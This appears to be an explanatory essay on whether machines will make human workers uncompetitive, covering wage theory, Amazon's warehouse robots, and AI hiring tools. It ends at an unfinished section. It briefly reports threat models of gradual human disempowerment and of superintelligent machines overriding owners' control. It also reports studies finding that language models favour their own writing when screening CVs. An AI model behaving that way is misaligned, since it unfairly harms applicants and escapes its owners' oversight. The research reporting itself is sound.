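# The replacement of human workers by machines and the risk that people become economically uncompetitive

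## How a worker becomes uncompetitive, and the argument in outline

Machines have been taking over human work since industry began. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they took over much physical labour, and later in the twentieth century computers took over much routine data processing. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that each of these changes left large areas of work that only people could do. Workers moved into those areas, and over the long run wages rose with output.

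Some economists and AI researchers argue that if machines (software and robots that do work, whether or not they use AI) come to do better than people at nearly everything, employers will have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs. Many people could then become uncompetitive, meaning that employers would hire them only at a wage too low to live on, or not at all. A more speculative claim is that owning the machines would not keep people in control of them.

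### Tasks, wages and the price of a machine

A task is one unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A warehouse worker, for example, picks items off shelves, packs them, and tells a supervisor when a box arrives crushed. Automation means a machine does a task in place of a person. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) gives the example of the telephone exchange, where a million long-distance calls once needed several thousand operators and, thirty years later, a few dozen. Augmentation means a machine makes a person more productive at a task, as a spreadsheet lets an accountant check more accounts in a day. One machine can do both. Software that drafts contracts automates the drafting and augments the lawyer who negotiates them.

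The most an employer will pay for a worker depends on the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker. Suppose one more packer lets a depot send out an extra $200 of orders a day, after other costs. The depot gains from hiring at any daily wage below $200, and in a competitive market rival employers bid the wage up to about that figure. If a machine can do the same packing for $90 a day, the depot will no longer pay a person more than $90 for it, even if the person packs as well as before. That limit falls whenever the machine gets cheaper.

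Wages also have a floor, called the subsistence wage, which is the lowest wage on which a person can live. If food, rent and the bus cost the packer $80 a day, the floor is $80. Once the machine costs $70, the packer is uncompetitive at packing. Korinek and Stiglitz add that employers would not hire people at $70, because workers who cannot cover their living costs do not stay fit to work. Without help from the state, the result is unemployment. Pay near the floor was normal for most of history. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), land was scarce before the Industrial Revolution, and population grew until an extra worker produced just enough to survive. Industry then made labour the scarce input, and since then output in the advanced countries has grown about twentyfold and wages have risen greatly.

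A packer who can't compete with a machine at packing can still do other work in which they have a comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than others would, even if others do the task better. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles, and a tractor that can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. The tractor is better at both. But to plough an acre, the horse gives up five ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. People will likewise have a comparative advantage in something, but economists disagree about whether that work will pay a living wage.

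The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If an economy's income is $100 and workers get $60, the share is 60%. If income then doubles but pay stays the same, the share falls to 30% even though nobody's wage has dropped. So "wages no longer grow with the economy" is a weaker claim than "wages fall", and people often confuse the two.

The level of labor's share also depends heavily on the measure. The AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the American share at around 60% of GDP and call it remarkably stable for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which covers businesses outside farming, gives 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A later Bureau notice, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, lowers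 the figure to 52.8%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a third measure, from the Commerce Department, in which pay and benefits came to less than half of gross domestic income. Because the measures differ, it makes no sense to subtract one of these figures from another. The Bureau's series can be compared with its own past, though, and its record low fits poorly with the claim that the share is stable. The low does not by itself show that machines are the cause, since profits can grow faster than pay for many reasons.

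### The argument in five claims

Different authors defend different parts of the argument. Put together, it goes like this.

1. Machines take over tasks that people now do. This fails if machines mostly augment people, or stall at a narrow range of tasks. The evidence is in deployed systems and employment records.
2. Machines come to do better than people at the work on which an organisation's success depends, such as deciding what to invest in. A company might automate all its routine work and still find people better at this. Experiments that give machines and people the same work bear on it most directly.
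3. Organisations that keep people in that work lose to those that do not. Even where machines are better, the law may require a human decision, customers may insist on one, or a firm may have no serious rivals. What would settle the matter is a record of how firms that hold back fare against firms that do not.
4. Wages then follow the cost of machines and no longer grow with the economy. This fails if some necessary work stays out of the machines' reach, because that work can become more valuable as everything around it gets cheaper. Economic models show which assumptions lead to which result, and wage statistics show whether anything of the kind has begun.
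5. Ownership of capital stops giving people control. It might not: people without wages could live on shares, land or public funds and go on directing the companies they own. The evidence here consists mainly of arguments about ownership, drawn from economics, law and politics.

Each claim can be false even if all those above it are true. For example, a haulier could run driverless lorries for decades under human managers whom no software can match. The claims also don't all depend on the ones before them. A monopolist may replace its staff just to save money, so wages could come under pressure even if competition never forced any firm to replace its workers. There is also less evidence for the claims towards the bottom of the list. Researchers can count the robots in a warehouse, but nobody has yet observed an economy in which people own everything and do none of the work.

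### Why look at logistics, hiring and security

Almost every organisation has to move goods, choose people and protect assets, so logistics, hiring and security are useful areas in which to study machines at work. All three mix routine with judgement. Logistics and security also involve physical work, where robots have to deal with real surroundings. Kulveit and colleagues write that firms have handed some logistics choices to algorithms, and they expect the same to happen with hiring decisions.

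Hiring is especially important because it is where an organisation decides whether to take on a person at all. Security affects who has control, because whoever or whatever guards a building or network can in principle lock its owner out.

The success of machines in these three functions is good evidence that they take over tasks, but much weaker evidence that they can do the work that makes an organisation competitive. A parcel carrier's success depends on its logistics, but a law firm with flawless automated guards still depends on its lawyers.

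### Leontief's horses and what came after

The best-known image in this debate comes from Leontief, who compared workers with the farm horses that tractors had replaced, in a 1979 article based on testimony to the US Congress. Part of his point was that the harvest per remaining horse kept rising while tractors were displacing horses, so by the usual measure the horses were becoming more productive even as they became useless. Rising output per worker therefore does not prove that workers are safe.

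He also thought that shorter working hours were no longer helping to prevent unemployment. Between 1870 and the mid-1940s the average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours to 42, which greatly reduced the supply of labour without putting anyone out of a job. But in 1977 the normal week was still 41.8 hours. In 1982 he went further and wrote that labour might not remain the principal factor of production (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2016).

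The fullest version of Leontief's argument is his chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He argued that a displaced worker is no more guaranteed another job than a displaced horse was. Accepting lower wages can delay replacement, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the switch from horses to tractors, but machines keep improving, and wages, like rations, can only be cut so far. He proposed a political remedy, shorter working hours combined with public transfers of income, and remarked that things would have gone very differently for horses if they had been able to vote. He made an exception for creative imagination, the one human faculty that seemed to him irreplaceable.

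Leontief's forecast did badly over the next few decades. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and, as *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts, has generally stayed far below that since. Median real wages did not fall either. Most economists came to dismiss the comparison. It has limits, but the failed forecast is evidence against Leontief's timing more than against his mechanism, which needs machines far more general than any that existed in 1983.

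In a 2017 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz defined worker-replacing technological progress as the arrival of machine labour that is a perfect substitute for human labour, and used simple models to work out its effect on wages. They saw distribution as the main difficulty, since the gains would in principle be large enough to compensate everyone who lost. Near the end of the paper, they also worried that if machines became vastly more intelligent than people, human owners might be as unable to enforce their property rights as a two-year-old would be against adults.

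*Gradual Disempowerment*, from January 2025, centres on that worry. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people's work, and that this arrangement could gradually end without any machine seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs. The paper also casts doubt on Leontief's remedy, because a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care how its citizens vote. The argument is based on reasoning about incentives, and no society has yet gone through the change it describes.

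### Why earlier automation did not end work

One reason is that the amount of work is not fixed. A horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times as much as a horse with a cart. This made transport cheaper, and people shipped far more goods, although some observers in eighteenth-century England had concluded that the country would need far fewer horses. Another reason, which Leontief stressed, is that people had to guide the machines of the industrial age, so human minds became more valuable as human muscle became less so.

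New kinds of work also appear. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, traced them through the lists of job titles that US census staff have kept for decades, which added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. They estimate that most current employment is in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also matched the texts of patents to occupations. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled the tasks the occupation's workers perform. New job titles appeared where augmentation was strong, but automation did not predict them. Employment grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation.

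That record is reassuring overall, but the trend is less so. Automation's job-eroding effect seems to have grown since 1980, while augmentation's job-creating effect has not, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too coarse to be sure. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, reach a similar result from industry data. They attribute three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement of workers from old tasks, slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. Both studies predate the current generation of AI.

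AI might differ from earlier machines in its generality. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still decides which calculations are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems increasingly do both. If that continues, newly invented tasks will not provide jobs for displaced workers, because machines can learn those tasks too, and probably faster. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a trained AI system can be copied for the price of the computing capacity.

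Many economists are unconvinced. In their conference slides *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) describe two camps, named for how capable they expect the technology to become. The "techno-pessimists" expect AI to be another wave of automation, painful for some people but harmless in the long run. The "techno-optimists" expect it to match people at thinking, the last field in which people have the edge, and so to make their labour redundant.

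Making a worker uncompetitive takes far more than automating their current job. Karnofsky, in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, imagines that AI makes every American truck driver unnecessary, and argues that the three million or so drivers would find other jobs. To keep them out of work permanently, machines would have to outperform them at essentially every task anyone would pay for, from caring for the elderly to delicate manual work. Research and engineering may require less dexterity and less human contact than many low-paid jobs do, so he concludes that machines might well be able to replace scientists before they can leave truck drivers permanently out of work.

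## Machines in warehouses and freight

Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses and more than 1.5 million employees. Its first big step in warehouse automation was buying Kiva, a maker of robots that carry shelves, for $775 million in 2012. The robots brought goods to warehouse workers, who had previously walked for miles to find them.

Most of what outsiders know about these robots comes from Amazon's publicity or from leaked planning documents that Amazon disputes. Publicity tends to leave out failures, and plans often change. Reporters' visits and a few academic studies provide some check on both.

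### A parcel's path through the warehouse

A fulfilment centre is a warehouse that stores goods and packs customers' orders. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026), published in the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, describes a tour of one in Kent, Washington. About 3,500 people work there, and the site can handle more than a million items a day. A newer centre in Shreveport, Louisiana, opened in 2024 with eight kinds of robot, and Amazon has published a description of what each kind does.

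At Kent, workers unload goods from lorries onto a conveyor belt. At the centres that Amazon opens to visitors, workers take goods off the trailers by forklift or by hand. Unloading is awkward for a robot because a trailer can be full of boxes of many sizes, and any box may be heavy, torn or wedged behind another.

The next step is stowing, which means finding a place for each item on a shelf. At Kent a person stands at a workstation, takes goods from a bin and fits them into a tall shelving unit called a pod. Each pod holds a mix of products, so the worker has to judge what will fit and sometimes push other items aside. Amazon built a robot with a sense of touch, Vulcan, that can do much of this work. But *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025) reported that Vulcan was running in only a couple of buildings in late 2025. It handled only the top and bottom shelves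 of each four-shelf pod, and people did the rest.

Machines do nearly all the storage work. At Kent, flat wheeled robots called Hercules carry the pods around a fenced area. They navigate by floor markers, and central software plans the traffic. A few workers restart stalled robots and clear obstructions. Storage was comparatively easy to automate because Amazon could design the surroundings for the machines, with standard pods and no passers-by. Shreveport has a larger system, Sequoia, which can store 30 million products, according to Fortune (2024). Amazon says it identifies and stores stock up to 75% faster.

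When a customer orders something, a robot brings the right pod to a picker. At Kent, a projector lights up the part of the pod that holds the item, and the picker moves it to a bin. Software determines where to look and what to take, so the picker's work is mainly finding the item by sight and handling it. The handling is still hard to automate because a picker may have to lift a paperback, a bag of marbles and a wine glass one after another without dropping or crushing any of them. Robots are getting better at this, though. Fortune reported that Sparrow, a robotic arm at Shreveport, could grasp items from a selection of 200 million products.

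Packing is partly automated. One machine at Kent measures a single item and applies the right amount of wrapping, and machines at other sites make paper bags to fit each order. People still pack many of the orders that contain several items. Software selects the box and a dispenser supplies the tape, but the packer has to work out how to fit the items together.

After that the work gets easier for machines, because every item is in a closed, labelled package. At Shreveport a robotic arm called Robin moves packages from the conveyor onto wheeled robots. Another arm, Cardinal, picks single packages out of a pile, reads their labels and places them in carts. It can lift up to 50 pounds, which spares workers some heavy lifting. A robot called Proteus then takes the carts to the loading dock, using sensors to avoid people and obstacles. *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with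 Robots* (New York Times, 2025) reports that people hardly touch an item at Shreveport once it is packaged. At the centre in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee, that Fortune described in 2024, people still loaded the lorries. Loading is as awkward as unloading, and the loader also has to place each box so that the trailer fills up without anything being crushed.

Machines do best where Amazon has made the objects or surroundings uniform, and people still do the work where things are crowded, fragile or oddly shaped. This division is shifting, but not always as Amazon announces. In October 2025 the company introduced Blue Jay, a set of coordinated robotic arms that combined three workstations into one. Greenawalt (2025) wrote in Amazon's announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, that the system had gone from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more years for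 earlier robots. In tests at a site in South Carolina, it could pick, stow and consolidate about 75% of the types of item that Amazon stores. Four months later Amazon added a note to the announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay but would use the underlying technology in other projects.

Amazon did not explain the decision in that note. One possible reason is that a robot that handles 75% of item types still needs a person or another machine for the rest, and keeping both can cost more than keeping only the person. The episode is a reason not to count announced robots as working ones. Amazon still plans to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026. In June it showed a warehouse robot that takes conversational instructions, according to the Tucson Post's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands*.

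### From the warehouse to the door

Parcels go by lorry from the fulfilment centre to a delivery station, often by way of a sorting centre. The delivery station is the last stop before the customer and is much less automated. In *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations*, on the news site GeekWire, Bishop (2026) wrote that visiting one can feel like going back in time. Workers often sort parcels by hand, bag them and set them out for the drivers.

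Amazon has considered building "fully automated" delivery stations, according to an internal plan called Project Tetromino that Business Insider obtained. The new stations would process packages 2.5 times as fast as current ones. A pilot site would cost $103 million in 2028, and Amazon would add five more sites in 2029 and ten in 2030. The technology might come from Boxbot, a Californian company whose storage trays put packages into the right order for loading a van. Boxbot advertises a process up to ten times faster than sorting by hand.

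An Amazon spokesman said the details were inaccurate and did not reflect current plans. Even if the leaked timetable were right, Amazon would have only 16 automated stations by the end of 2030. The plan is better evidence of what Amazon thinks may be technically possible than of what will happen to the people who sort parcels now. Amazon is also testing automated unloading, sorting and scanning at a centre in Dortmund, Germany. It says its work on delivery stations is meant to complement its workforce.

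Companies have begun using driverless lorries on routes chosen to suit them. In the spring of 2025 the American company Aurora started carrying commercial freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the request of Paccar, the lorry's manufacturer, though the software continued to drive. Another company, Kodiak, had by then supplied driverless lorries to haul sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, largely on private roads.

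These were very small fleets in a country with about three million truck drivers, and they were doing the most predictable part of the job. A long motorway run between two depots is more like a fenced warehouse floor than a city street, and it can recover the cost of the equipment because the lorry can keep going when a driver would have to rest. But drivers also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, reverse into cramped yards and deal with customers who refuse deliveries. Driverless freight can leave much of this to depot staff, so some driving jobs could become local before they disappear.

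The final stretch of delivery is even harder to automate. Amazon relies on many contract drivers, who have to find the right entrance, climb stairs and decide where to leave a parcel when nobody answers. A self-driving van would take over the driving but would not carry the parcel to the door.

### Software that assigns the workers

Amazon is also automating part of the supervisors' work. In June 2026 Business Insider reported on internal documents about Full Facility Load Balancing, a system that checks roughly every three minutes which parts of a warehouse have too many or too few people, and flags workers to move. The documents projected savings of nearly seven million hours of labour and $193 million a year, according to a summary in Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Amazon said that the figures were inaccurate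 and came from hypothetical models, and that managers remained in charge.

At 2,000 hours a year, seven million hours is the work of about 3,500 full-time employees, or only 0.3% of Amazon's American workforce. Assigning people calls for more judgement than carrying shelves, and many managers evidently don't think Amazon's staffing software does it better than they do. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), citing a later Business Insider report, says managers have repeatedly overridden, disabled or dodged the software. They complain that it misses what is happening on the floor and overreacts to brief slowdowns.

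Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change the managers' behaviour, and it planned to have the system enforce them. The software may be better and the managers may be protecting their habits, or head office may prefer a uniform rule to local knowledge. Comparing output at sites that follow the software with output at sites that ignore it would help show which explanation is right, but Amazon has not published such a comparison. Project Eluna, which Amazon announced together with Blue Jay, is a less forceful version of the same idea. It is an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little human direction) that predicts bottlenecks and recommends responses, but leaves the decision to the operator.

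### Jobs cut, hires avoided and tasks changed

Headlines about robots "replacing" workers can refer to three different things. A company may dismiss people whose work a machine now does, keep its staff but hire fewer new people as it grows or as others leave, or employ as many people as before but give them different tasks. The evidence from Amazon's warehouses is strongest for changed tasks, fairly good for avoided hires and weak for dismissals.

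The figures on hiring come mainly from the documents the New York Times described in October 2025. Amazon's American workforce had more than tripled since 2018, to almost 1.2 million. Its automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people by 2027, which would save about 30 cents on each item. Executives told the board they hoped to keep the workforce from growing while selling twice as many products by 2033, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations.

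Avoided hires are difficult to verify because they depend on how many people Amazon would have employed without the robots. If staffing had to double along with sales, keeping the workforce flat would avoid about 1.2 million hires, so to reach 600,000 the planners must have assumed that staff would otherwise grow more slowly than sales. Some of those 600,000 jobs might never have existed even without the robots, because without the savings from them Amazon's prices might be higher and its sales lower.

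According to the documents, Amazon's Shreveport site needed a quarter fewer workers in its first year than it would have without automation, and Amazon expected that reduction to reach about half in 2026. It planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. An older centre at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, had roughly 4,000 workers. After its conversion, Amazon expected it to process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people, or up to about 57% more items per worker. It planned no layoffs there and would let the number fall as people left. Attrition spares current staff but leaves fewer openings for people looking for work. One local man told the newspaper that he had not seen a job listing at the warehouse for five months.

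Amazon spokeswoman Kelly Nantel disputed this account, saying the documents reflected one team's view and gave a misleading impression, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots*. She said the company was about to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season but would not say how many of the jobs were permanent. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, argued that savings in one part of the business pay for jobs in another, such as new delivery depots in rural areas.

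Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, went further when Del Rey asked him whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer as the robots improved. Brady insisted that it would have at least as many, because more robots would bring more orders, which would give people more errors to fix and more machines to maintain. This could be true of some buildings, and Amazon says that certain sites will have more employees after conversion. But it also projects that orders at Stone Mountain will grow by a tenth while the workforce shrinks by up to 30%, so extra orders do not always make up for the labour saved.

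A Wall Street Journal analysis, which Del Rey cites, found that Amazon had fewer employees per building than at any time in the past 16 years. Automation could explain this, but Amazon has also opened many small delivery stations, which would lower the average even if robots had replaced nobody.

The large job cuts Amazon announced in October 2025 were in its offices, where it eliminated about 14,000 corporate positions, some 4% of the total. A few months earlier, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written that AI would reduce the corporate workforce, but Del Rey thinks blaming AI for most of the cuts is too simple. In its memo, the company said it was reducing bureaucracy and moving resources to its biggest bets, which include tens of billions of dollars a year for data centres and other AI infrastructure. Spending on AI could therefore lead to job cuts even if AI does none of the work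 of the people who lose their jobs.

The economist Daron Acemoglu told the New York Times that once Amazon finds a profitable way to automate, other companies will copy it. If he is right, competition would lead many other firms to automate work they would otherwise have hired people to do. This is still a forecast, and the effect on total employment depends on where else people find work.

### The work that remains

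Some of the remaining jobs are better paid. Shreveport has more than 160 robotics technicians, who earn at least $24.45 an hour, while ordinary hourly workers start at $19.50. But technicians are only about 8% of its 2,000 employees. At Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, robots also do much of the repetitive work and some workers have moved into technical roles, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Knows?* (2026). When an interviewer asked Mohammed Khan, a senior manager at Amazon, whether machines might one day take over the warehouse's jobs and his own, he gave no forecast.

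For most workers the job has become less tiring in some ways and more intense in others. The best evidence on this is about injuries. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025, ILR Review) associates warehouse robots with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, cause people to miss work, while non-severe ones, such as sprains and strains, often lead to lighter duties.

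Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) used data from more than 140 American Amazon warehouses for 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Their working paper lists its method as "difference-in-differences-in-differences". This method measures how the gap between two groups changes, then compares that change across a further condition, which cancels out lasting differences between the groups. It is much stronger than a simple comparison of warehouses with and without robots, but it is not an experiment.

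The split probably arises because robots take over heavy lifting and long walks, while the remaining workers repeat a few movements at a faster pace. Non-severe injuries rose especially in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) also draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites called the work less exhausting, but some reported having to pick two to three times as many items as workers elsewhere. The two percentages do not show whether total injuries rose or fell, because that depends on how common each kind was at the start. The data end in 2020, so they mostly concern robots that carry shelves, not the newer robotic arms.

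Simpler counts conflict. Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its other sites, according to figures quoted by the labour law blog OnLabor. The blog adds that the serious injury rate at Tracy nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. But Amazon's figures for 2022 put injuries that led to lost working time 18% lower at its robotic sites, though GeekWire noted that the company did not disclose how many sites it had compared. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. A count of "serious" injuries that includes people moved to light duties would include many cases that Burtch and colleagues class as non-severe.

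Injury rates are a poor guide to other aspects of job quality. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed more than 1,500 hourly workers at 16 fulfilment centres of an American retailer he calls Sigma. All did the same kind of work, but some centres used robots, some conveyors and some carts that workers pulled by hand. Workers at the robotic sites had less say over their work, used fewer of their skills, felt less secure and were less satisfied than those with carts. Their answers resembled those from the conveyor sites. Other differences between the buildings or their workers could explain these results, but the survey suggests that making workers more productive need not make their jobs better.

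Robotic workstations may make pickers easier to replace. A picker with a cart has to know the building, find the item, lift it and bring it back, while one at a robotic workstation mostly takes out the item that a light points to. If a robotic arm could do that reliably for less than the picker's wage, little else in the job would still require a person.

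## Machines in the selection of job applicants

Recruiting, like warehouse work, consists of separate tasks, and software now does several of them. People still make most final hiring decisions, but they often see only the applicants whom software has ranked highly, and sometimes know them mainly through the software's reports.

### From the CV to the offer

Software first parses a CV, sorting its text into fields such as employers, dates and skills, so that a computer can compare applicants. Parsers can learn to do this from CVs in which people have labelled the fields.

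The next step is to score the applicants, for example by comparing each CV with the job advertisement. More than 11,500 organisations use personnel software from the American company Workday, which sells a feature called Candidate Skills Match that makes this comparison, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Simple systems count matching keywords. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also recognise that "ran the night shift" is evidence of supervising people.

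Another method compares applicants with people who applied in the past. Software trained on recruiters' earlier choices learns to repeat them, including their prejudices. Software trained on how well past hires performed, or how long they stayed, depends less on those choices, but the employer has no such records for the people it turned down.

The scores produce a ranking of applicants, and many of the rejections can happen at this stage without anyone deciding on them. If 1,000 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, nobody has considered the other 950.

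Some employers then have software hold the first interview. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works on the recruitment platform micro1. The system draws up a list of skills from the job description. In an interview of 30 to 40 minutes, it asks about each skill and follows up on the answers. It then rates the applicant on each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Recruiters get a report with a link to the recording, which they mostly don't open.

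Software can also use test results and the employment records of earlier recruits to predict which applicants will stay in a job. Aka and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues (2017), who found that when managers overrode such a test score, the people they hired left sooner than those the score favoured.

### An AI interviewer and 70,000 applications

The strongest evidence on machines as interviewers comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025). The two economists worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for large companies. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, paying about $280 to $435 a month. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. A random draw assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The other 13,396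 could choose between the two.

The voice agent converts speech to text, uses a language model to compose a reply, and speaks it. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI. The agent and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, which had up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standard test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment tested the machine's ability to gather information about applicants, not to judge them.

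| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| still had the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, the AI interviewer raised offers by 12%, starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. When Jabarian and Henkel asked PSG's recruiters to predict the results, 48% expected lower retention with the AI interviewer and only 13% expected higher.

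The gain in retention came from more applicants starting work. Recruiters made more offers to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, and a larger share of those who accepted turned up for work (73% against 69%). Of the people who started, about 82% in each group were still there a month later. If the recruiters had simply lowered their standards, one would expect the extra hires to do worse. In a revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

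One likely reason for the extra offers is that the AI was more thorough. It covered at least ten topics in 50% of its interviews, against 25% for recruiters, who more often stopped early when an applicant failed some requirement. Another possible reason is that recruiters had conducted the human interviews they judged, but not the AI interviews. Separating the two roles might raise offers even if humans did both. An extra group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another judged, would have helped to settle this. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

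Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably helped, since the AI could interview them at any hour. The procedure may also have nudged them towards the AI, because when applicants didn't respond to the invitation, the AI phoned them, explained the process and asked which interviewer they wanted. Those who chose a human did slightly better on the tests, with an average language score of 3.37 out of 6, against 3.14 for those who chose the AI. About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine, and another 7% ended because of a technical failure.

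### Senior and unusual posts

Customer service recruitment is unusually well suited to machines. PSG was constantly filling many similar jobs and could make an offer to anyone above a certain standard. A company looking for a finance director has to choose one person from a few whose careers have little in common, and a bad choice may take years to show. Retention after one month is almost useless for judging that kind of decision. The AI interviews also moved applicants from low scores to middling ones without increasing the share of top scores, which matter most when there is only one post to fill. Jabarian thinks voice AI is for now probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*.

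Aka and colleagues found similar results at micro1, using statistical models to predict which candidates would pass a final interview with a human manager. They scored each model by how often it ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding the AI interview report raised the score from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates, but only from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest. Employers can already learn a good deal from the CVs of people with longer careers.

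In one of two experiments, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly decided whether recruiters saw the interview report when drawing up their shortlists. Managers who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the finalists. They passed 46% of the finalists chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The margin of error is wide, the posts were junior, and two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1.

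AI interviews also led many applicants to drop out. In the other experiment, which covered 34,493 applications for a junior engineering post, about 75% of those invited to an AI interview never completed it. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied recorded interviews that an AI assesses. Aka and colleagues report that, in its experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, requiring such an interview cut the share who continued by about 53%, with the largest effect among women and the most qualified. At micro1, by contrast, qualifications and other observable traits explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

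This seems at odds with the Philippine applicants' preference for AI, but they were choosing between two interviews of similar length, while at micro1 the AI interview was an extra step. An employer can interview everyone cheaply with AI, but each applicant still has to spend half an hour or more on the interview.

### Bias in CV screening

Screening software can also select for the wrong things. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 CVs written by people before such models were widely used, and had several models write a new opening summary for each. A model then compared a human summary with its own summary of the same person's career and picked the one it judged stronger.

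A score of zero means no preference. After adjustment for writing quality, the larger models scored between 67% and 82%. A score of 82% means a model would choose its own version in about 91 of 100 pairs of equal quality. Models also chose their own summaries in cases where human judges preferred the human-written ones.

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in which a model chose four of ten CVs for interview. Five CVs were human-written, and the other five had summaries written by the same model. Those with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen, depending on the occupation. The gap was among the largest in sales and accounting.

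Instructing GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the CV cut its bias score from 82% to 61%, and combining its vote with those of two small models cut the score to 30%. The models in the study are now old, and they judged only a few sentences at a time, without reference to a particular job. Real screening tools process the whole CV, which should dilute the effect, so these percentages may not apply to them.

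Bias by race and sex in language models has changed direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair differed only in their names, which were typical of either Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found a slightly smaller gap of 1.6 points among human employers when they sent some 83,000 applications to large American companies.

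Every later model had either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black applicants. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, and most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear bias by race or sex.

So bias found in one model is a poor guide to bias in the next, and an employer that switches models may get different biases. But Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence for a change between generations. They also used a single set of instructions and did not test for bias by age or disability. Even a gap of two points may matter, because many employers may use the same model, and an applicant it marks down at one company may then meet the same bias at the next.

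### When applicants use AI too

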